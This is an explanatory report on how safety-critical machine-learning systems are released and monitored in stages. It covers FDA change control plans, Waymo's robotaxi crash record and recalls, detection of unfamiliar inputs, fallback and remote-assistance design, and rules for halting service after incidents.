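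In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) propose linking the claims in a safety case to measurements from operation, such as the share of traffic cones that a car fails to detect. Confidence in a claim grows gradually while the measurement stays within its limit and drops immediately when it doesn't. Assessors can re-evaluate some claims at each major software release and give old evidence less weight until new results arrive, but they still have to choose how much less. The demonstration used a simulated construction zone.

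### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission when a change could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get some of these changes authorized in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) recommends that the plan have three parts.

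1. **Description of modifications.** The maker lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also states whether people or software will carry out the change.
2. **Modification protocol.** The maker sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance.
3. **Impact assessment.** The maker describes the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests address the risks.

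If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out the listed changes without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol. Common changes, according to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, include retraining on new data to improve performance and adding new inputs. If a retrained model misses a pass mark, the maker can't release it under the plan. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new submission, and so will most changes to the plan itself.

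IMVARIA updated Fibresolve under such a plan. Version 2 had to meet the original accuracy targets, and the maker had to show that it was less than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 both at detecting the disease and at ruling it out. It passed, with confidence intervals that excluded a drop of more than about one point on either measure. But the 10-point margin is wide. In a large enough study, a version that detected 35% of cases instead of 41% could also pass. Several such losses could add up if the maker compared each version only with the one before, so it is important to compare each version with the original and keep a fixed minimum.

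Few makers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found that 43, or 5.4%, had one, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). Only 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%.

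Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. One likely barrier is that the maker has to foresee the changes when it applies, which *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says is often impossible for innovative AI devices. The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. Having to foresee changes is a serious limit for edge cases, because a maker can plan to retrain its model on new scans and specify the tests the result must pass, but it can't describe the repair for a failure that nobody has seen.

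## What the expansion of driverless taxis has shown

Waymo's taxi service is the largest staged release of a driverless car so far. The company began in 2009 as a Google project and still belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. Its cars have had a crash rate well below that of human drivers, but since late 2025 a series of failures has led to five safety recalls in 12 months.

### Waymo's growth

Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a small service in Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American car insurers fund. By November 2025 Waymo also served Atlanta, and CBT News's figures for each city add up to 2,500 cars.

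Waymo's driverless mileage also grew quickly. It had reached 100 million miles by July 2025 and was growing by 2 million a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In May 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reported 170 million miles, ten cities and more than half a million trips a week. The service had reached 15 cities by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), and Waymo had about 4,500 driverless vehicles by November.

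Waymo added freeways separately. California approved passenger trips on Bay Area freeways in March 2024, but for some time Waymo used them only with a person at the wheel. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on Freeways in First for US* (2025) reports that Waymo began driverless freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025. Waymo offered them first to users who had signed up for new features, then gradually to others. On 21 November, California expanded Waymo's permitted area to include the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). Waymo moved into the new area more slowly than the permit allowed, and made a large extension in August 2026.

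### Cruise, Tesla and Zoox

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost its permission to operate after one crash. In August 2023 California let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a collision is normally safer than blocking traffic, but the software had failed to recognise that she was under the car.

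Three weeks later, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It called the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Officials said Cruise had not at first told them about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and General Motors gave up its robotaxi business in December 2024. A regulator that approves an expansion in steps relies on the company to report what happened in the previous step, so a company that loses the regulator's trust can lose the whole service.

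Tesla and Zoox are at earlier stages. Tesla started in Austin in June 2025 with ordinary cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each, and later began to remove the employees. It has since introduced the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. Federal regulators opened an investigation one day after the Cybercab's launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Zoox, which Amazon owns, started with a vehicle that has no steering wheel, offering free public rides in a small part of Las Vegas in September 2025.

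Nobody outside these companies can say which approach has been safer. Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, but they don't have to report their mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes from 2021 to 2024 that were serious enough to report to the police, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company.

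### Comparing crash rates

Even with enough mileage, it takes a lot of work to compare robotaxi and human crash rates fairly, because their crashes are reported differently. Human drivers don't report about half of all their crashes and a third of those that cause injuries. Until 2025, robotaxi companies had to report even minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park.

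In the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of robotaxi crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag opened, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes that happened on public roads with the automation engaged, and 64 of these involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

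Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in the study period and had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, reports a rate of 4.06 for human drivers, which the researchers calculated from police-reported crashes in the same areas and years. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

Chance can't explain a difference this large. At the human rate, there would have been about 203 crashes in 50 million miles. If the crashes are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 60% to 76%. The interval doesn't account for errors in deciding which crashes to count, but the researchers would have had to leave out about 140 reportable Waymo crashes for Waymo's true rate to match the human rate.

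Results varied around the average from city to city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. The data end in 2024, before Waymo offered the public driverless rides on freeways, so the study provides almost no evidence about such rides.

Waymo also funds and publishes its own comparison, which covers more miles. It estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and raises the human figure to allow for unreported injury crashes. A March 2026 version gives these numbers of crashes with any reported injury.

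| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 262 | 10 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 102 | 57 | −44% |
| Pedestrian | 66 | 5 | −92% |
| Single vehicle | 46 | 2 | −96% |
| Cyclist | 46 | 7 | −85% |
| Vehicles side by side | 44 | 10 | −78% |
| Secondary crash | 35 | 11 | −69% |
| Motorcycle | 31 | 6 | −81% |
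| Other | 13 | 3 | −78% |

These add up to 111 crashes instead of 645, a reduction of 83%, which is close to the IIHS figure for injuries. The adjustment for unreported crashes raises the human total, but it can't account for most of the gap. If the human total were a third lower, Waymo's would still be 74% below it. Other drivers probably caused many of the front-to-rear crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

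The figures for particular types of crash are less certain. Waymo has said its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. That matches the table, which shows 5 such crashes against an expected 66, but with so few crashes, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 40 times.

Neither comparison can support a claim about deaths. At the national rate used earlier, human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.5 deaths in the 50 million miles that IIHS studied and 1.9 in 170 million. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 16% chance of completing 170 million miles without a death, and the rule of three requires 275 million miles without one. The company must also decide which deaths to count. In January 2025, one person died when a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stationary vehicles that included an empty Waymo,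 a crash that is not evidence of how well the Waymo drives.

### School buses

When a US manufacturer finds a safety defect, it has to file a recall with NHTSA, even if it can fix the defect by sending new software to the cars. Waymo's filings therefore give a dated history of its failures.

The failure involving school buses came from a software update. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The old feature caused this problem only when combined with the new predictions, so testing either one alone might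 not have revealed it.

Waymo sent a correction to its cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. The school district in Austin had recorded 19 illegal passes, including one in which a student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school, but its police chief said the company refused, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo*. Waymo therefore had no temporary restriction while it repaired the software.

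The problem recurred on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo had finished the update, when one of its cars passed a bus that had been stationary with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further cases from January 2026, including the one described earlier in which a remote assistant gave the wrong answer. The school district's attempt to help train the cars also failed. Koopman stresses that nobody has established the cause, but he speculates that it is end-to-end learning, in which a single model learns to turn sensor data directly into driving. This approach can produce sophisticated behaviour with less engineering, but if the model learns something bad, it may be very hard to find the training data that will correct it.

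In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal review of the repair. NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* reports that most of the incidents in its first investigation happened after the repair was supposedly complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Later changes may have worked, but police can issue a citation only if somebody records the violation, and schools were closed for much of the summer.

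### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down but kept going. The failure was in the car's response to the hazard, so a better flood detector would not have been enough.

Waymo reduced its operating domain the same day, changing its maps and adding weather limits to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles while it worked on a permanent repair. The new limits did not end the problem. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas after cars entered flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Limits based on weather have this weakness because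 a company can learn from a forecast that flooding is likely in a city, but the car still has to deal with a street that floods unexpectedly.

### Roadworks and closed lanes on freeways

Waymo had an early warning about road closures in April 2024, when one of its cars pulled into a coned-off area near a San Francisco freeway ramp and other vehicles, including five more Waymos, followed it. *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (San Francisco Standard, 2024) reported that clearing them took up to half an hour. According to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, a Waymo engineering director told reporters before the freeway launch in November 2025 that collisions are more severe on freeways and that roadworks and police activity can be different there. Waymo later had trouble with both roadworks and police activity.

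The first failures listed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) came after five months of public freeway service. On 11 April 2026 a car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into roadworks, and five cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day until it had improved how its cars received information about planned closures. On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it could find and correct the causes.

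The software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given more weight to avoiding other hazards. A passenger in one of the May incidents told CBS News that his car sped up among the construction signs while police chased it (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, began updating them on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The new software was supposed to recognise roadworks more reliably, give them higher priority and slow the car down when it might be driving through them.

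Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The incidents included three cars entering roadworks on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on another freeway. California banned Waymo's cars from state freeways on 11 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

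In April and May, Waymo withdrew its cars within about a day of a cluster of incidents. But in the autumn, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, it suspended freeway service nationwide only after California acted. On 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, though it had no permanent repair ready. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

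### Police hand signals

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, again for 4,488 vehicles, because of a crash on 8 May. A police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's cameras, and the intersection looked clear. The car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. An NHTSA (2026) crash report that seems to describe the same event puts the Waymo's speed at 8 mph and lists no injuries.

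The car needed to keep following the officer's instruction after the officer was out of view, so recognising signals more accurately in each image would not have prevented this crash. Waymo began sending out a repair in mid-September and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. None of these accounts mentions a temporary restriction during the four months before the repair began, and it is too early to know whether the problem will return.

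### How a low crash rate and new failures can occur together

A growing fleet can have more failures each year even while each car becomes safer. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and encounters a new kind of failure every 10 million miles, or ten a year. If engineers halve that rate while the fleet grows to 300 million miles a year, the fleet will encounter 15 a year. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars, but a Los Angeles Times analysis found that its crash rate per million miles was falling.

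Many of the failures also don't appear in crash statistics. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash rate, and neither do the eleven closed-lane incidents of October and November. But eleven incidents without a collision are weak evidence of safety. Even if nearly one in four such incidents led to a collision, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in eleven.

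Robotaxis and people tend to fail in different situations. Human drivers often crash because they are drunk, tired or distracted, and driverless cars avoid these causes on every trip. In Waymo's table, nearly half of the injury crashes avoided are collisions at intersections. But robotaxis can also make mistakes that most people would not, such as failing to act on an officer's order to stop given a few seconds earlier. Removing a common human mistake can still lower the total risk by far more than several rare new mistakes raise it, at least while the new ones cause little harm.

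A low average is less reassuring about mistakes that many cars make at around the same time. Five Waymos drove into roadworks on one day in April, seven in May and three in November. If people are working behind the cones, several cars could endanger them before the company reacts.

### What supporters and critics infer

Supporters think regulators should give most weight to the total record. Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of state road-safety offices, responded to the IIHS study by warning against overreacting to a single incident or viral video. They have a good argument. If Waymo stopped operating and people drove the same miles at the average human rate, there would be about 2.8 more police-reportable crashes per million miles, or almost 300 more a year at 2 million miles a week.

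But the total record can't show that Waymo is ready for a road type that hardly appears in it. The 68% reduction is strong evidence about Waymo's service on city streets up to 2024 but weak evidence about freeway roadworks in 2026, for the same reason that 3 million mostly dry miles are weak evidence about heavy rain.

Koopman is more pessimistic about the failures. He argues that a dangerous mistake is a safety problem even when nobody gets hurt, because "getting lucky doesn’t scale." More vehicles in more cities will encounter more edge cases, and he thinks reducing the remaining risk to an acceptable level will take at least a decade, if it is possible at all. The repeated failures with school buses and closed lanes support his view that a repair may not work even when engineers know exactly what they are trying to fix.

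But the failures don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. People also pass school buses illegally and drive into roadworks, and a list of incidents is not enough to tell whether Waymo's cars do so more often. Waymo told Fox Business that its repaired cars handled school buses better than people do. To check this, outsiders would need to know how many stopped school buses its cars encountered and how many they passed, with the same figures for human drivers. They would need similar figures for freeways, because eleven incidents after the summer repair might mean that the repair failed, or that the cars encountered far more closures than in the spring and made mistakes at a smaller share of them.

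Others object to using human drivers as the benchmark. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still an unlivable standard, since human drivers kill so many people. This is a reasonable argument for demanding further improvement, but a poor one for keeping a safer car off the road in the meantime, unless the car discourages people from using something safer still, such as public transport.

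California's DMV took account of both kinds of evidence in November 2026. It banned Waymo from freeways, where the same failure had returned after a repair, but let it continue on city streets, where its crash record is good. The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its cars can handle roadworks and emergency vehicles.

Regulators may find it harder to judge later steps in the expansion. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the present system for collecting crash data isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues had to read crash descriptions one by one, which they consider unsustainable as incidents increase. They recommend better national collection of crash and mileage data so that researchers can calculate crash rates sooner and for every company.

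## Recognising unfamiliar inputs in service and pulling back

Waymo began fixing how its cars handle flooded roads and closed lanes only after they had driven into them. Developers can't find every edge case before release, but they can reduce the harm by detecting unfamiliar inputs, adding a safe fallback and having people ready to help. They also have to decide when an unexpected event is serious enough to restrict the service.

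### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The simplest detectors use the model's confidence. For example, an image classifier gives each possible label a probability, and the detector raises an alarm if the highest probability is low. This method takes almost no extra computation, but it fails when the model is confidently wrong.

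Other detectors measure how far each image is from the training data. A neural network turns the image into a list of numbers that represents its contents, and the detector compares this list with those of the training images. If even the nearest of those lists is far away, the detector raises an alarm.

Developers can also train several models on the same data, starting from different random settings, and run them together. The models usually agree on familiar inputs, so disagreement suggests that an input is unfamiliar. But five models need about five times the computation of one, and they may all make the same mistake because they learned from the same examples.

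*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors by the area under the curve, which here is the probability that a detector scores a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one. Across four standard sets of unfamiliar images, a detector that used the highest probability averaged 0.82, and one that used distance to the nearest training images averaged 0.91. The paper's own detector, InterNeg, checks whether an image matches the names of known classes better than it matches a large set of unrelated words. It reached 0.97 on Textures, a set of images of surface patterns, but only 0.84 on NINCO, whose classes are closer in meaning to the training classes.

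*Towards Open World Detection* (2025) explains that researchers call unseen classes "near" when they resemble the training classes, and call very different inputs "far". *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) treats a disease missing from the training data as near and a different type of scan as far. A detector that reliably rejects a skin photograph sent to a chest X-ray model may still miss a rare lung disease in an ordinary X-ray.

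Improving a model's accuracy can make its unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 image classifiers that shared an architecture but differed in training. No detector was best for all of them. On average, detection improved with the classifier's accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, then declined slightly as newer training methods raised accuracy further. Developers should therefore retest the detector whenever they retrain the model.

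The tests can also be misleading. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports an area under the curve of 0.326 for a detector of unfamiliar documents, much worse than guessing. The test labelled one class of documents as unfamiliar even though the detector's reference data included it. When the researchers properly excluded that class, the result rose to 0.911. Their audit of 24 standard pairs of datasets suggests that this mistake is uncommon in published benchmarks, but a team could easily make it when building a difficult test from its own data.

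A team can try to predict how accurate its model will be under new conditions, instead of judging each input. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten methods for this on 29 datasets. The methods worked for some changes, such as artificial damage to images, but not for every kind of real-world change. A team that tests its monitor only on artificially blurred images may therefore trust it too much.

Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, says large pre-trained vision models have greatly improved anomaly detection, but warns that no method is guaranteed to detect everything new. The road worker's stop sign is a hard case for all these detectors because every object in the scene is familiar.

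### Why rare inputs lead to so many false alarms

Suppose that one input in 100,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of familiar inputs. In ten million inputs, it would catch about 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise about 100,000 false alarms.

| | Unfamiliar | Familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Alarms | 95 | 99,999 |

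There are about 1,050 false alarms for each real one. In general, if u is the share of unfamiliar inputs, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the number of false alarms per real one is

f(1 − u) / (du)

To get one false alarm for every correct alarm at the same detection rate, the developers would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 105,000. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is this low would take more than 300,000 familiar inputs with no false alarms.

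These numbers make it impractical to send every alarm to a person. Waymo (2026) said in February that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, for 3,000 vehicles that drove over four million miles a week. If each car ran the detector once a second and averaged 25 miles per hour, the fleet would have about 5.8 million false alarms a week. If an agent took 30 seconds to dismiss each one, Waymo would need about 290 agents on duty at all times, about four times as many as it had. False alarms would probably come in runs, because successive images are similar, so an agent could dismiss several together. But people who see a thousand false alarms for each real one are likely to stop paying attention.

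Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more unfamiliar inputs. Developers can instead match the response to the strength of the alarm. A weak alarm might make the car slow down a little and save the recording, while a strong one that lasts for several seconds might trigger a call for help. Developers can also require a second detector to agree. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first's, there would be about 11 false alarms for each real one, and the pair would still catch 90% of unfamiliar inputs. Detectors that share a camera or training data will do worse, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

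A detector with many false alarms is still useful for finding training data. In the example, engineers who reviewed only the inputs that triggered alarms would look at 1% of the total and find 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

### A checker and a fallback

Another defence is to check what the system is about to do, whether or not the input is familiar. Salako and Muhammad describe a design with a "doer", a "checker" and a "fallback". The doer is usually a learned system that proposes a path for the car. The checker examines the proposal and the intermediate results used to produce it, such as the detected objects. A selector then approves the proposal, rejects it or switches to the fallback, which tries to bring the car to a state of minimal risk.

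A checker can be much simpler than the doer. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second, takes half a second to react and can slow by 6 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) ≈ 26 metres

If lidar detects a stationary object 27 metres ahead and the doer's plan is to continue at the same speed, the checker should reject the plan without needing to identify the object. In the Tempe crash, for example, a checker would have needed only the position and movement of the woman with the bicycle.

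This simple checker would not help with a flooded road, which can look flat and empty to lidar, or with understanding a hand-held stop sign. It also needs to be independent of the doer, for example by not relying on the same camera.

A more sensitive checker isn't always safer, because the fallback has risks too. Suppose the doer makes a dangerous proposal once every 10,000 miles, the checker misses 1% of these, and one miss in ten injures someone. The misses then cause one injury every 10 million miles. If the fallback operates every 1,000 miles, mostly because of false alarms, and injures someone once in 1,000 uses, it causes one injury every million miles, ten times as many as the misses.

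Stopping as a fallback can put people in danger. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped because of what police called a system malfunction. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries. Stopped cars can also block traffic for hours, as Waymo cars did when they ran out of power in holiday gridlock on 4 July (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*).

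Pulling over is usually better than stopping where it is if the car can still steer and detect a safe place. KrASIA reported that when hail hit Beijing in September 2025, fallback systems in Pony.ai's robotaxis pulled the cars over. A remote assistant spent several hours checking that each had stopped safely and calling the passengers. But the failure that triggers a fallback may also prevent the car from pulling over, and pulling over can be the wrong choice after a collision, as the Cruise crash showed.

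### Remote assistance

Robotaxi companies also employ people who can help remotely when a car's software requests it. Koopman thinks robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without this support, except within very narrow limits. He sets out four conditions for remote support to be safe.

1. The car must recognise that it needs help. This is difficult because learned systems tend to be overconfident in edge cases, and a car that doesn't request help will carry on with an action it has never learned to do.
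2. The assistant must understand the scene. A live view may not be enough. The assistant may need to look back to see whether a person lying on the road fell or was hit, or whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile earlier.
3. The assistant must have enough time and authority to act. Understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds, and a car at 65 mph travels about 290 metres in ten. Company rules may also forbid the assistant to move the car.
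4. The company must limit the effects of human mistakes. If a car can't tell whether a light is red and the assistant wrongly says that it is green, the car has no good way to detect the error. Training, qualification and monitoring of assistants can make such errors less common.

All four conditions have to hold at once. If each held independently in 95% of edge cases, all four would hold in only 81%. In the Austin school bus incident, the assistant's wrong answer alone made the arrangement fail.

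Waymo and Koopman disagree about how much responsibility remote assistants have. Waymo titled its own account *Advice, not control* (2026), and Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that its cars can reject a suggestion. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that staff had never moved its robotaxis remotely in US road operations, though they could move a stopped car in rare circumstances. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman accepts that the assistants don't steer the cars, but argues that deciding whether a light is red is part of driving. He has the better argument on questions like that one, since the ability to reject advice is little protection when a car requested it because it couldn't judge the situation itself.

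Senator Markey also asked six other companies about their remote operations. His office concluded that fully driverless cars need much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than cars with a person behind the wheel.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in these requests created a backlog.

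In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo said the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals during the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual number, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. Its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes during the day, some for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

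*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a stalled Waymo that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and two others that obstructed firefighters. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides, because the cars were still on the streets. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the mayor told reporters that he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be removed.

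Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. A hypothetical example shows how a fleet can outgrow such a precaution. Suppose that assistants can answer 40 requests a minute and that, in a blackout, each car drives for ten minutes between requests. A hundred cars would make about 10 requests a minute, which the assistants could easily answer. But 800 cars would make 80 a minute, so the queue would grow until about 400 cars were waiting. The other 400 would then make 40 requests a minute, as many as the assistants can answer, and each car would wait about ten minutes for a reply. Tests with a hundred cars would not reveal this problem.

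Koopman told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's problems during the blackout were an "operational management failure", not a software failure. This fits the main facts, since the cars could cross dark signals but Waymo could not answer all their requests. The software still contributed by making so many requests.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a region as blacked out. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes a Waymo director as saying cars in such a region no longer need to ask for help at dark signals. This should prevent the same backlog, but it removes a human check and doesn't help if cars need help with something else in the next emergency. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants federal rules to require backup remote operations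 for catastrophic failures. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman says regulators should require proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, so outsiders can't calculate how large a surge in requests it could handle.

### What to do after a surprise

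After a dangerous surprise, a company should first limit further exposure and then look for the cause.

1. **Restrict the scope.** The company stops using the system in conditions that could produce the same failure. If it doesn't know the cause, it should choose a wide restriction. After a car enters a flooded street, for example, it might suspend service wherever forecasters expect heavy rain.
2. **Preserve the data.** Engineers save the sensor recordings, the software version, the checker's decisions and any exchange with a remote assistant before newer data overwrite them.
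3. **Look for similar cases.** They search the whole fleet's records, including trips that ended well. A commenter on Koopman's essay suggests that for every Waymo stuck in floodwater, several probably drove through shallower water without trouble.
4. **Repair the cause.** This may be a map, a staffing plan or an old precaution as well as the model. Dietterich recommends keeping the design process on standby, so that engineers can resume it when they need to adapt the system.
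5. **Test the repair.** Engineers run the regression tests and add variations of the new case in simulation and on a track.
6. **Restore service in steps.** They count encounters with the situation, not total miles. To show that the repaired car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters, they need about 3,000 without a failure. If the fleet has only 50 such encounters a year, most of the evidence must come from tests.

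### Near misses and halting rules

A company that waits for an injury before it follows this procedure will miss many earlier warnings. Dietterich recommends counting anomalies and near misses, because both can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone. Cars can detect some near misses automatically, such as passing too close to an object or braking and steering very hard.

A single near miss should trigger a restriction if a crash was avoided only because someone else got out of the way, or if a car entered an area where people were working. A failure that returns after a repair should also trigger one, as should the same mistake by several cars on one day. Less serious events, such as hard braking, are common enough that the company can set a limit on their number.

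Suppose a fleet averages two near misses of a certain kind a week, and the company restricts service if there are six or more. If the events are independent, the rule would trigger by chance about once in 60 weeks. If the true rate tripled, it would have a 55% chance of triggering each week. A limit of four would detect the change sooner but would restrict service needlessly about once every seven weeks. The company also has to adjust the limit as the fleet grows, or the extra driving alone will trigger the rule.

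Problems with support staff should count as near misses too. According to the city's filing, on 8 June 2025, more than six months before the power cut, dispatchers had to call Waymo's hotline five times during another emergency, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. If Waymo had treated this as a near miss, it might have tested how its staff would cope with a larger surge.

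It is best to fix the halting rules before the service begins. During an incident, managers know what they will lose by suspending the service but can only guess what harm this will prevent, so they have a reason to wait for more evidence. If the limit isn't already set, they can also choose one that the latest results satisfy. A fixed rule also helps prevent unnecessary halts, because a single alarming video doesn't have to stop the service if the event falls below the limit.

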